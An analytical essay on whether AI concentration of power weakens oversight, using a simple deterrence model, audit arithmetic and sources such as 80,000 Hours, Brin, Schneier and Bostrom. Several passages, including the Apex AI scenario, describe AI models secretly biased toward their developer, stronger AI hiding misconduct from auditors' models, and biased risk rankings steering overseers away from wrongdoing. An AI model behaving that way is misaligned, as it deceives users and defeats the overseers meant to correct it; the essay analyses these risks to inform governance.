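The main objection to the argument about places is that a short list of companies to inspect also gives those companies more influence over the inspector. An inspector with three companies to watch depends on them for information, and perhaps for a future job, and each has a great deal to gain from winning the inspector over. Beck and colleagues summarise international reports warning that banks can become too big to discipline and then use their influence to shape the rules. Sastry and colleagues likewise expect that if governments control more compute, powerful actors, including corporations, may try to capture the regulator. In the deterrence condition, p would rise while q, the chance that a penalty follows, fell.

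Beck and colleagues found that countries with concentrated banking systems had fewer crises, which is some evidence against the idea that large banks routinely bent policy in dangerous ways. But banks could have won many favours that never caused a crisis, such as weak consumer protection, and the study would not have detected them.

A second reply is to have several inspectors. Sastry and colleagues discuss a proposal for multiparty control, under which chips would run a very large training job only after several parties had each signed it cryptographically. The signatories might be a government regulator, an independent auditor and an international body. If a company had a 30% chance of capturing any one of them, and the three were independent, its chance of capturing all three would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or under 3%. Real inspectors are unlikely to be so independent, since the same company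 can lobby or hire from all of them. Each signatory would also have a veto that it could abuse. Still, several overseers can watch three companies more easily than three thousand.

Barnett's paper suggests another answer, though he does not frame it this way. He rates each way of losing control over AI by how easily governments could undo it. He considers the influence of AI companies reversible, losing track of existing hardware difficult to reverse, and progress in algorithms almost impossible to reverse. If those ratings are right, it is better to have a short list of things to inspect and a captured inspector than a long list and an honest one, because a government can replace the inspector. However, a government that is itself captured has little wish to replace the inspector.

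### Making patrols cheap

The argument about attention starts from overseers' limited time, which leads them to prefer alarms to patrols. *Design sketches* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, describes an AI tool that could ease this limit by automating open-source intelligence (OSINT), which means working out what someone is doing from mostly public material. Analysts and investigative journalists already do this, but it takes so long that most news coverage is produced without it. Large organisations and intelligence agencies can pay for it, so they know more than everyone else.

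Forethought's tool would have a database of facts and earlier inferences about people and organisations, an engine that relates each news story to the database, and a summariser that picks out the main points. If a newspaper reported that a ministry had moved a large contract to a new supplier, a reader could click on the report to see who stood to gain, what the minister had said before and how the supplier's ownership had changed. The tool might also give three possible explanations, with the evidence for each. Much of the information it needs is already public, in financial disclosures, organisation charts and past statements. Forethought also expects a collective benefit, because people are harder to mislead when many of them have similar analyses.

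A more ambitious version of the argument is that AI could help oversee the centre from within. If AI becomes good enough to do a company's research, there will be a great many AI workers of that quality, and people could in principle assign some of them to check the rest. These checkers could read every decision log, test whether the reasons given for decisions are sound, audit the accounts and report what they find. People could also move into oversight, with help from AI assistants. How far to trust the AI checkers depends on how far anyone can trust AI in general, but the centre faces the same problem when it relies on AI for its own work.

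A simple example shows why this would make patrols more effective. Suppose an audit office has 40,000 contracts to check, of which 200 are corrupt, and its staff have time to read 2,000. Even if they recognise every corrupt contract they read, they will find only 5% of them, so p is 0.05. Now suppose an AI model reads all 40,000 but recognises only 40% of the corrupt ones. If the staff can check everything it flags, p rises to 0.4, even though the model misses most of the corrupt contracts.

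The size of this improvement depends on the number of false alarms. If the model also flags 1% of the honest contracts, the staff receive about 480 files, of which one in six is corrupt, and can easily read them all. If it flags 10%, they receive about 4,060, of which one in fifty is corrupt, and can read only half. p then falls to about 0.2, which is still four times what they managed without AI. With the earlier illustrative figures of 100 for the penalty, 6 for the gain from misconduct and 0.8 for q, the staff alone would not deter the misconduct, but the AI patrol would at either false-alarm rate.

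AI patrols would also catch problems that alarms miss. A model that reads every file could find wrongly granted benefits and secret scores that nobody complains about. But someone would still have to want to run the patrols, and although AI makes the work quicker, it doesn't make voters more likely to reward members of Congress for doing it.

The two arguments strengthen each other because an AI patrol works best on records that are complete, searchable and in one format, and a centre tends to keep such records for its own use.

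### Tools and records

The case for cheap patrols assumes that overseers get both the records and an AI model good enough to read them, but having a centre doesn't guarantee either. Forethought acknowledges that much of the relevant information is private, and that it is often most closely hidden where analysis would be most valuable. Automated investigation would also give people a new reason to choose carefully what they reveal. The AI tool might present guesses as findings. If its results keep improving with more computation, the richest users will get the most from it, and they could include the organisations that the public wants to watch.

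Forethought replies that so much public information goes unused that the tool would probably do more good than harm, though it is not confident of this. The reply is most convincing for actors who have to publish a lot, such as listed companies and elected officials. It hardly applies to an AI developer's internal models or a security agency's databases, which an overseer needs a legal right to access. AI auditors inside a company help upward oversight only if someone outside can choose what they examine and read their reports directly. If they report only to the chief executive, they improve downward oversight but may leave outsiders no better informed.

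Audit offices could get AI tools more easily than the cost of training might suggest. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but can then run on a single cluster of only a few. Barnett sees this as a danger because it makes a trained model so hard to contain, but it also makes it easier for an audit office to use one. Anyone can download the weights (the trained parameters) of the leading open models, which take up around one terabyte and fit on an ordinary disk. The office could therefore run such a model on its own machines, without sending confidential files to an AI company or asking permission from one it might later have to investigate.

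An auditor may not need the best model. Matching 40,000 invoices against a company register is a task of fixed difficulty, and it gets cheaper every year because the cost of a given level of capability is falling, which also weakens the compute chokepoint. This helps the auditor less when the centre uses a stronger model to disguise what it is doing, because the auditor's task then gets harder as the centre's capability grows.

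## The case that a centre is harder to oversee

An audit office can use a cheap AI model to match invoices against a company register, but a ministry with a better model may be able to keep the match from turning up anything suspicious. People who think centralisation makes oversight harder expect the ministry to win such contests. They also expect AI to let a centre do without employees who might object, to let it supply the information its overseers rely on, and to make it rich enough to influence the rules.

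80,000 Hours makes the broadest version of this case. It says it is highly uncertain about the scale of the problem, and it knows of only a few dozen people working on AI-driven power concentration. The case so far rests mostly on reasoning and hypothetical examples, with little data.

### A centre with better AI than its overseers

80,000 Hours gives two reasons to expect a capability gap. As AI becomes more dangerous, developers will probably restrict access to the best models. That may be a good way to prevent misuse, but it could mean that only a few executives or officials can use those models. The first developer to automate AI research might also get far ahead of the others, if each generation of AI speeds up work on the next (an "intelligence explosion").

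How much a gap matters depends on what the overseer is trying to do. In the earlier example, the audit office's model recognised 40% of corrupt contracts, so p was 0.4. Suppose the ministry now uses stronger AI to make its corrupt contracts look ordinary, and the model recognises only 5% of them. With the same illustrative penalty of 100, gain of 6 and q of 0.8, the expected penalty falls from 32 to 4, and the misconduct becomes worthwhile. It is worthwhile only if p is below 0.075, so the ministry has to hide more than 92.5% of its corrupt contracts from the model. That may be hard if the misconduct involves bribes, because a bribe has to reach somebody and a court can order a bank to produce its records. A slanted forecast is easier to hide because it leaves no such trail.

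AI models can be hard to inspect. A developer might build one that secretly favours a particular person or group while appearing to serve its users. According to 80,000 Hours, existing demonstrations of this are very basic and easy to detect, and detection will improve. But auditors may not get enough access to test a model properly, and if one company has a large lead, others may lack AI sophisticated enough to find the problem.

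Overseers could fall behind the pace of change even if the centre hides nothing. Voters get a say every few years, and 80,000 Hours suggests that AI could change the world so quickly between elections that voting has little influence. An audit of last year's accounts would also come too late to have much effect.

### Fewer people who might object

Powerful people have always needed many others to carry out their decisions. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. As 80,000 Hours points out, their leaders have to convince workers that the work is good, or at least acceptable. Workers who aren't convinced can leak, refuse or go slow. If AI does the work, leaders have fewer people to convince.

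Misconduct may be less likely to be reported when fewer people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If a hundred people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If five people know, it is about 10%. Real insiders share managers, lawyers and loyalties, so the figure for a hundred people is probably too high. The figure for five may also be too high, since a leader who needs only five people can choose the most loyal.

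Unlike reporting, refusal can stop misconduct that no overseer hears about. Even when it fails, the leader has had to spend time, money or favours winning people over, which reduces G, the gain from misconduct. Automation therefore both lowers p and raises G.

In *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (The Regulatory Review, 2025), law professor Michael Livermore calls this resistance "friction" and argues that liberal democracy depends on it. Officials argue with each other, talk back to their superiors and delay decisions they oppose, and Livermore thinks even an elected government should have to face this. He distinguishes "algocracy", in which algorithms support institutions that people still run, from "algoarchy", in which nobody is left to resist. Keeping a human in the loop is not enough to prevent algoarchy, because if thousands of isolated workers click "approve" on whatever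 the software proposes, people are formally in control but have no occasion to argue.

Albania's government has announced that an AI avatar will select the suppliers for all its contracts, worth more than a billion dollars a year. Livermore thinks this may be defensible, because corruption in Albanian procurement is a recognised problem. But officials can also use contracts to respond to their communities and to build alliances that challenge the governing coalition, and software that stops an official from favouring a cousin might stop this too. Officials can use the same discretion to resist bad orders or to take bribes, so automation harms oversight in offices where resistance matters more and helps it where bribery does. Livermore offers no evidence on how common each kind of office is.

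Competition could lead companies to replace staff with AI even if nobody plans a power grab. AI may be cheaper than employees, and people may slow down work that AI could do faster alone. A company that keeps its staff to preserve internal scrutiny may lose business to one that doesn't. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect this pressure throughout the economy, government and culture, and predict that those who resist it will eventually lose their positions to those who don't. A company can also move its employees away from important decisions long before it dismisses them.

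An organisation with fewer people in charge is also easier for someone else to take over. One executive is easier to bribe or threaten than a whole department. A government that wants to seize a company needs its engineers' cooperation if they run it, but needs much less of their cooperation if AI runs it. So even a well-intentioned leader may leave behind an organisation that a worse one can easily capture.

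Rozenshtein (2025) applies a similar argument to the US presidency in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*. Rozenshtein writes that the "real constraint on presidential power has always been practical, not constitutional" (quoted in DiNapoli, 2026). A president needs officials to carry out orders, and would need fewer if AI could carry them out. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) expect AI to "come for the federal workforce" sooner or later, under this administration or another. In April 2026, the executive branch's inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI, of which 1,818 were deployed or in pilot (Washington Examiner, *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*). These totals do not show how many uses replaced someone who could have objected.

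There is reason to doubt that automation will remove this check. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* that even artificial general intelligence does not promise a truly "post-human bureaucracy". They see AI as a way of reorganising relationships among people, as markets and bureaucracies are, and expect imperfect technology to clash messily with imperfect institutions. They understate what current models can do when they describe language models as producing text that loosely approximates human reasoning, but even an agency with excellent AI can depend on people to agree on its purpose.

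Automation may also change who works in an organisation more than how many people work there. 80,000 Hours thinks entry-level office jobs may go first, leaving an expanded class of managers who each oversee many AI agents. These managers would know more than the clerks they replaced, but they would also be closer to the leadership and have more to lose by speaking out.

Finally, AI workers could refuse unlawful orders. 80,000 Hours lists training AI to follow the law among the possible remedies. AI clerks that did this reliably could resist unlawful orders in every office, including those where human staff would have kept quiet. Livermore would presumably reply that an algorithm "will always salute sharply and carry out its orders". That is too strong a claim about all possible AI, but the centre usually chooses which AI it employs. If it can replace a law-following model with an obedient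 one, it can remove this check whenever it wants.

### Overseers who rely on the centre's information

An overseer may get its briefings, search results or advice from AI that the centre supplies. 80,000 Hours worries that such AI could be subtly biased in favour of the company that built it. The company might have trained it that way deliberately, or might never have considered how its training could skew the advice. Overseers would then need an independent way to notice the bias.

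The audit example shows how a biased tool could be worse than no tool. Staff who pick 2,000 of the 40,000 contracts at random would find about 5% of the corrupt ones. If they instead ask the ministry's AI to rank the contracts by risk, and it puts all the corrupt ones near the bottom, they would read the top 2,000 carefully and find nothing. They would still have legal access to every file, and the ministry would not need to destroy or withhold any.

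A centre can also try to change an overseer's mind directly. 80,000 Hours imagines AI being used to study each member of Congress and lobby them with offers of money and highly capable AI help with re-election. The Law and Technology Workshop's (2025) summary of Rozenshtein's argument about presidents lists AI-driven propaganda to dominate the information environment, near-perfect automated enforcement of laws, and weaker oversight of national security.

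80,000 Hours considers such interference the least studied of the dynamics it describes, and accepts that people may already be quite good at resisting persuasion. Overseers can also take a fairly easy precaution by putting the same question to AI from an unconnected supplier and investigating any disagreement. This would expose a tool that favours one company, but might miss a bias that all the suppliers share, such as one against regulating AI companies.

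### Wealth and the rules

Workers earn about half of world output, roughly $50 trillion a year. If AI does much of their work, much of that money could go to the owners of AI instead. By comparison, Walmart, the company with the largest revenue today, takes in $680 billion a year, about 0.6% of world output.

Such wealth could buy lobbying and political support, but 80,000 Hours also describes a less direct effect. Governments currently have a financial reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and contented people work more productively and pay more tax. If AI companies paid most of the tax, governments would lose that reason, and might cater to the companies instead. Kulveit and colleagues similarly think that institutions in general have served human interests reliably only because they needed people to take part.

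Suppose three AI companies pay most of a government's taxes, and a regulator proves that one of them has broken the law. The company warns that a heavy penalty would force it to move its data centres abroad, so the finance ministry has a reason to press for a mild settlement. Overseers have seen, understood and judged the misconduct correctly, but the consequence does not follow. In the deterrence condition, q falls while p stays the same.

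A company would not need to be richer than everyone else for this to happen. 80,000 Hours considers a company or country that outgrows the rest of the world combined, but notes that it would have to start with more than half of world output, give up gains from trade and stop its technology from spreading. It calls these economic routes quite speculative. Wealth also attracts opposition from politicians and rival businesses, who stand to lose influence, and a government that depends on three companies for its revenue has a strong motive to keep control of them.

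### The Apex AI scenario

80,000 Hours uses a story about an invented US company, Apex AI, to illustrate how the mechanisms might combine. In 2029, Apex's AI matches human scientists at AI research and then improves very rapidly. Competitors, including some in China, are only months behind. The US government responds by consolidating all American AI development under a classified Oversight Council of officials and lab executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analytics and AI advisers.

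Seeing is the first step of oversight to fail, because the public, the press and most legislators no longer know what the project is doing. The council's other members can still see what it is doing, but largely through Apex's systems. Neither failure requires superhuman AI. They happen because the government has kept the project secret and bought its information systems from a company it is supposed to watch.

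By 2032, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue, and the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and another developer, Paradox AI. The merged company would control 60% of the computing power used for American AI. The council's economic models predict that blocking the merger would let China overtake the US and cause economic collapse. Many citizens consult their own AI advisers, usually weaker versions of Apex or Paradox models, and hear persuasive arguments that the merger serves the national interest, and the proposal is quietly dropped.

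By this point the president and the public no longer understand what is happening, because the council's AI is subtly furthering Apex's interests and less advanced models cannot detect it. They cannot judge the merger reliably either, because they measure it against the goal of beating China, using forecasts from systems with a stake in the answer. The president can still impose a consequence in principle, but is now convinced that doing so would be a disaster, or at least cannot convince others that it wouldn't be.

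By 2035, the US economy has tripled in size while other countries have stagnated. Apex's and Paradox's AI systems draft most proposals, evaluate the options and decide what reaches the other council members. The executives could seize control of the council but don't need to, because thousands of small recommendations already produce the decisions they want. Nobody outside the two companies can get an unbiased enough picture to organise a penalty, so the last step has failed too.

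The story is deliberately stylised, and any of its events could have gone differently. If the council had bought its advisers from several suppliers, or published its economic models for outsiders to check, the president might have won the argument over the merger. Apex never has a majority on the council, so its influence depends on the other six members continuing to use its systems.

### How the mechanisms combine

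In the scenario, each mechanism strengthens the others. Apex's technical lead makes it the council's supplier, which gives it influence over what the council believes. That influence saves the merger, which brings more computing power and wealth. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar loop that involves no secret plan. Companies that profit from replacing people use the proceeds to shape policy and public opinion, and then profit more.

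Because p and q multiply, several moderate changes can weaken deterrence as much as one large one. With the AI patrol, the expected penalty is 32 and the gain from misconduct is 6. If the ministry's better AI halves p, the expected penalty falls to 16. If biased advice halves p again, it falls to 8, which still exceeds the gain. If the ministry's influence over politicians then halves q, it falls to 4 and deterrence fails. An overseer who studied each change separately would have found that none of them was enough to end deterrence.

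The mechanisms need quite different levels of AI:

| Mechanism | Effect on deterrence | AI it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Better AI than the overseers | Lowers p | A modest lead for some tasks, and very advanced AI for an overwhelming one |
| Fewer people who might object | Lowers p and raises G | AI that can do the staff's work |
| Control of overseers' information | Lowers p, and q if it discourages penalties | Any AI that overseers trust |
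| Wealth | Lowers q and may raise G | None for ordinary lobbying, but AI that replaces much of human labour for a government to depend on its taxes |

The most dramatic versions of this argument depend on AI that may be a long way off. In a survey cited by 80,000 Hours, leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every human task by 2047, but a 50% chance that all occupations would be automated only by 2116. The less dramatic versions don't need such a breakthrough. Kulveit and colleagues argue that incremental progress would be enough to erode people's influence, even without a sudden takeover.

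Small groups have also seized power without AI. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967, and ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Both coups succeeded because other forces did not intervene. 80,000 Hours notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, where plotters would need many more people to cooperate or stand aside. AI would matter most in these democracies, if it could do the work of those people or confuse the ones who might intervene.

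### Could competition keep power dispersed?

80,000 Hours accepts that power might stay distributed without special effort. The feedback from automated AI research may be too weak for any developer to get far ahead. Competition may keep giving the public better models. People may also decide against using AI to grab power because they fear it will not reliably do what they want. Almost everyone, including most people who are powerful now, would lose out if a tiny group took control, so they have good reason to resist if they can tell what is happening.

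Competition addresses the capability gap well. If four companies have similar models, an overseer can use one company's model to examine another's, and each company has a reason to expose its rivals. Competition does much less to address the loss of staff. Four rivals may each replace their employees faster than a monopolist would, because none can afford higher costs than the others. They may also lobby together against rules that would burden them all.

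80,000 Hours warns that more government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to grab power but easier for officials to do so. In the scenario, the council that the government creates to protect the country becomes the centre.

### Does slow change give overseers time?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a different reason to doubt the more alarming forecasts. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. A new drug, for instance, still has to go through years of clinical trials however quickly AI discovers it. Their argument develops a theme from *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity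 and the internet.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. They tested whether leading AI agents could do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This is evidence against a breakthrough like the 2029 one in the Apex story happening soon, though they plan to repeat the test as models improve. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would also limit the capability gap.

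If Kapoor and colleagues are right about the pace, legislatures would have time to pass disclosure rules, and audit offices to buy tools and train staff, before any centre became too hard to oversee. They regard existing institutions as a source of stability, but one that needs serious reform, and do not suggest that these institutions can wait.

However, overseers are organisations too, so they can also be slow to change. If a company takes six months to put a new model to use and its regulator takes three years, the regulator's tools will be two and a half years behind the company's, even if both had access to the model on the same day. An AI developer probably faces fewer obstacles than most organisations in adopting its own models, since it needs no procurement process and already employs the experts. Slow change helps overseers only if the centre changes more slowly than they do, and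 a slow average across society doesn't guarantee that.

Some obstacles to rapid change are also checks that automation threatens. Kapoor and colleagues count professional norms, organisational inertia and political pushback among the bottlenecks that limit AI's impact. A caseworker who insists on reading each file before stopping a benefit slows down the agency's new software but might also refuse an unlawful order. Reformers may honestly want to take that caseworker out of the process to speed up decisions, and a leader who wants no objections can give the same reason.

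## The case that it depends on who can see whom

On the third view of centralisation, AI has no fixed effect on oversight. The effect depends on how a society divides information, and the means of using it, between the centre and everyone else. For example, if software replaces a caseworker who might have refused an unlawful order, the public loses a check on the agency, but it might gain a better one if outsiders could read every order the software receives. The argument is older than today's AI and was originally about cameras.

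### Two cities with the same cameras

David Brin, a scientist and science fiction writer, published *The Transparent Society* in 1998. Its first chapter, *The Challenge of an Open Society*, describes two imaginary cities with cameras on every lamp post and almost no street crime. Only the police can see the pictures in the first city, while anyone in the second can view the pictures from any camera, including those inside police headquarters. An officer who arrests a teenage shoplifter in the second city follows the rules carefully because any number of strangers may be watching. Citizens can also look into the camera control room to check that the staff are watching only for violent crime.

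Both cities have downward oversight, but only the second also has upward oversight. Brin thought these were the only two options because the rich and the police would have cameras whether or not the law allowed it. He counted more than 300,000 cameras already in the United Kingdom, all sending images to the police, as in the first city.

Many of Brin's contemporaries wanted to help people hide, with encryption and privacy laws. Brin replied that in a contest between hiding and finding, the powerful and the technically skilled "will always have an advantage". He also thought openness could protect some privacy. People in a restaurant rarely stare at other diners, because somebody would catch them. If the owner put paper screens between the tables, a snoop could poke a hole in one and stare unnoticed.

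### Schneier's objection

Schneier (2008), in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, objected that mutual disclosure does not work between people with unequal power. Suppose a police officer stops someone and asks for identification. With the name, the officer can search police databases, open a record or put the person on a watch list. The person can ask for the officer's name too, but can do very little with it.

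Schneier, a security expert, suggests treating a person's existing power as the exponent in an equation for the value of new information. He doesn't write the equation out, but in a simple version, x pieces of information are worth x^k to someone with power k. Suppose a citizen has a k of 1 and the police have a k of 2. If each side learns ten things about the other, the citizen gains 10 and the police gain 100. If each learns twenty, the citizen gains 20 and the police gain 400. Both sides disclose the same amount in each case, but the difference between their gains grows from 90 to 380.

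By this reasoning, openness helps when it exposes the powerful more than the public. If the citizen learns twenty things and the police learn only four, the citizen's figure is 20 and the police's is 16. Schneier therefore supports open-records laws, cameras pointed at police officers, and cameras in offices where lawmakers meet lobbyists, but opposes mass surveillance of the public.

He gives the example of Erik Crespo, a seventeen-year-old whom New York police arrested over a shooting in 2005. A detective testified that he had never questioned Crespo, but Crespo had secretly recorded the interrogation on an MP3 player. After the defence produced the recording, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years in prison instead of fifteen, and the detective was indicted for perjury.

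### Brin's answer

Brin replies in *In Defense of a Transparent Society* that the powerful also get more out of secrets than other people do, so secrecy is no protection against them. He also thinks ordinary people can raise their exponent by joining campaigning organisations that pool their influence, and by benefiting from conflicts among elites, such as those between regulators and business magnates. In the simple equation, if pooling influence raises citizens' k to 2, twenty facts are worth 400 to them, the same as to the police.

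Brin also replies that to enforce one-sided openness, somebody has to decide who counts as powerful enough to watch. He expects the powerful to control that decision and exploit every exception. He asks whether elites have ever let anyone take away their ability to watch others.

Brin and Schneier barely disagree about upward oversight, as Brin points out, since both want the public to be able to record the police. They disagree about whether the public has to become more visible in exchange. Schneier has the better argument about equal disclosure, because learning an officer's name completes only the first of the four steps of oversight. Brin's doubts about one-sided openness are reasonable but overstated, since search warrants and tax confidentiality do restrict what officials may look at, though imperfectly.

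Brin also claims that judges throw out the case "every time" police arrest someone for recording them, but he gives no source. If judges reliably side with the person recording, that supports his point about divided elites more than his point about cameras. Crespo's recording had consequences because a defence lawyer could put it before a court that did not answer to the detective. The Peruvian monitoring letters similarly combined a civil society group with a national comptroller. If a centre absorbs or captures rival institutions, a citizen with a recording may have nowhere to take it.

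AI makes Schneier's exponent more concrete. When Brin was writing, a camera was of little use unless somebody watched its pictures, and neither the police nor the public could watch them all, but AI can. If both have the same pictures but the police have much better AI, the police will learn more from them, which is the same capability gap. Brin's remark that the skilled and powerful always have an advantage applies here too. The police and public in his second city would need to share the tools for analysing the pictures as well as the pictures.

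On his transparency page, Brin asks whether what a government knows about people matters more than what it might do to them, and he recommends watching its actions. That works well for an arrest in the street, which a bystander can film, but badly for secret scoring, which a bystander can't. Citizens would need access to the scoring system itself.

### The narrow corridor

Brin and Schneier worry mainly about authorities that are too powerful. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) also considers states that are too weak. It uses the "narrow corridor" of the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only while the state and society are roughly balanced in power. On one side of the corridor is the "despotic Leviathan", a state strong enough to suppress society, and on the other is the "absent Leviathan", a state too weak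 to keep order, provide basic services or protect rights.

The corridor is narrow because state and society both keep trying to gain power, and new technology can favour either. Bullock and colleagues cite an argument that factory employment helped democracy by making mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. If that is right, AI that replaces workers could have the opposite effect, which fits the worry about a centre that needs fewer people.

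Bullock and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Such AI could greatly increase society's "legibility" to the state, the political scientist James C. Scott's term for how far a government can measure what it governs. It could also help people conceal things, for instance through complicated financial structures or synthetic identities. Bullock and colleagues expect a "legibility arms race", and see an early version of it in electronic payments, which made economic activity easier for governments to track, and cryptocurrencies, which gave money launderers new options.

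More legibility can be oppressive even if officials only enforce existing law. In 2022 Tesla had to recall self-driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs. The software had learned this from human drivers, who often do it at empty junctions. The law had relied on police officers to use discretion in enforcing the rule. If AI monitored every junction, drivers would constantly be fined for breaking a rule that everyone breaks harmlessly.

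### Three channels

Bullock and colleagues describe three channels through which AGI could move a society within the corridor or out of it: decisions inside government agencies, the structure of those agencies, and democratic input.

"Artificial bureaucrats" could take over decisions inside agencies that now require an official's judgement, which could improve oversight of powerful people. The US tax authority audits many low-income recipients of one tax credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for rule-based software to check. A more capable system could also check the complicated returns of the rich. But nobody can punish an AI model as they would an official, and if many agencies use the same model, it can repeat the same mistake in all of them.

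Better detection also does little if nobody acts on it. Bullock and colleagues cite a field evaluation of a model used to detect fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that firms it had flagged did not exist, but the tax department had no clear process for following up, so it did so slowly and inconsistently. The model raised p, but q, the chance that a penalty follows, stayed low.

The structure of agencies may also change. In a "system-level" bureaucracy, software makes routine decisions centrally and few officials deal with the public. AGI could extend this to work that requires judgement, and a whole agency might become one AI system that runs as many copies of itself as it needs. Alternatively, separate AI agents could fill the offices of a traditional bureaucracy. This second design might be easier to oversee, because the offices would keep separate duties and records, and outsiders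 could compare one office with another. But if all the agents take instructions from the same few people, the separation would provide little check on those people. Bullock and colleagues warn that unless governments deliberately build in decentralised input, control will pass to very few people, which they consider incompatible with a free society.

Democratic input is how citizens tell the government what to do. AI could let millions of people take part in a consultation, or give each citizen a "digital twin", a model of that person's preferences that votes or comments on their behalf. Twins could strengthen upward oversight, since each could respond to far more decisions than its owner has time to read about. But whoever trains the twins could shift the result by influencing how they vote, without altering any votes after they are cast. Bullock and colleagues ask whether the twins would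 be accurate, and whether people lose something valuable by delegating their political judgement.

One of their more encouraging examples is Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add context to posts. Its algorithm favours notes supported by people on different political sides, and anyone can inspect the code. They also recommend "structured transparency", or sharing particular facts from a dataset without revealing the rest. For example, a ministry could prove to an auditor that no payment exceeded a legal limit without disclosing who received the money. This would address some of Schneier's concern, because the public could learn more about the government without exposing private citizens.

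The corridor is a useful reminder that weakening the centre does not always make people freer. However, Bullock and colleagues do not measure the power of either side, so the framework cannot show how close a particular country is to an edge. The two-sided picture also fits AI companies poorly. A company that becomes more powerful than its government is a non-state actor, but it may be as hard for the public to oversee as a despotic state.

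### Use without control

In *Balance of power* (December 2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, argues that the balance has been upset because inefficiency and the spread of ideas no longer hold large organisations back as they used to. Headquarters lost track of what its branches were doing. Ideas spread when engineers took their know-how to new jobs and when rivals bought products and took them apart.

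AI weakens the first of these limits, as in the café model. Buterin worries about the second because people can now use a technology without controlling it. Someone who bought a lathe could open it, alter it and keep using it even if the manufacturer objected. Someone who subscribes to an AI model sends questions to a company's computers and gets answers back, and the company can change or withdraw the model at any time. A billion people could use the model without being able to inspect it.

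Buterin therefore proposes compulsory diffusion, which would require the holders of a technology to share it. A law might, for example, require developers to publish a model's weights one year after training ends. An audit office with enough computers could then use models no more than a year older than the developer's newest, even if the developer had kept them all for internal use. Some developers already publish weights voluntarily, but how far these open models lag behind the newest ones depends on what developers choose to publish.

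Such a law would reduce the capability gap but would not give overseers the centre's records or computing power. It might also discourage developers from investing in models that they would soon have to give away. Brin's question about who decides which elites to watch also applies to diffusion, because someone has to enforce the law. A government could force companies to share their models while keeping its own secret, which would leave the state as the only centre.

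### The vulnerable world

The most serious objection to compulsory diffusion is that it would also help people who want to do harm. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered in the 1930s how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In this scenario, governments could not have kept the secret for long or removed the materials from circulation, and many cities would have been destroyed.

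Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- No institution can reliably solve global coordination problems.
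- People and states have very diverse motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as something at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

A rough calculation shows why diffusion matters. If one person in a million wants to cause mass destruction regardless of the consequences, a world of eight billion people contains 8,000 of them. If one person in 10,000 has the means, and the means are equally common among the 8,000, the expected number with both is 0.8. If technology spreads until one person in a hundred has the means, that number rises to 80. Penalties would not stop them, because the deterrence condition applies only to offenders who mind being punished.

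Bostrom concludes that stabilising such a world might require near-total surveillance. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI interprets the recordings as they arrive, and staff investigate anything suspicious. If the system cost $140 per person a year, covering everyone would cost less than 1% of world output.

This resembles Brin's first city, but Bostrom includes some protection against the watchers. AI and human overseers would monitor the staff. In one variant, 100 randomly chosen citizens would see an anonymised recording, and the authorities would get the original only if at least ten of them thought it needed investigation. He also suggests the system could require permission from several independent parties before it operates.

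He does not claim the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He acknowledges that such surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end for good. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

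### Spreading defences

Buterin replies that defensive technology can spread too. He calls his approach "d/acc", an alternative to "effective accelerationism", which favours rapid technological progress in general. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralisation, democracy or differential. He wants to develop technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, so that many people can hold powerful tools without a central authority watching them all.

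Bostrom agrees with part of this. He recommends slowing dangerous technologies and accelerating protective ones, such as monitoring for disease outbreaks and better air filtration. But he doubts this is enough when a defence is much harder to develop than the weapon. There may never be a good defence against a nuclear explosion, for example, and a vaccine that arrives two years after an engineered virus is too late for many people. Buterin's reply is therefore more convincing for some threats than for others, and a general argument about diffusion cannot show which kind AI will make more common.

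The danger also depends on what a society diffuses. Brin mainly wants to spread the ability to see, while Buterin mainly wants to spread the ability to build and control. Bostrom's objection is much stronger against spreading the ability to build and control. Publishing a government's contracts or a company's decision logs hardly helps a would-be mass murderer, whereas publishing the weights of a highly capable model might help. Releasing weights is also hard to undo, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. A society could therefore open the centre's records while being more careful about releasing its most capable models.

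But overseers who have the same records as the actors they oversee, but lack good AI, will understand less of them. A compromise would be to give courts, audit offices and perhaps some journalists access to the strongest models without releasing them to everyone. This would add very few potential attackers, but overseers would need their own copies or a supplier that the company they are investigating does not control.

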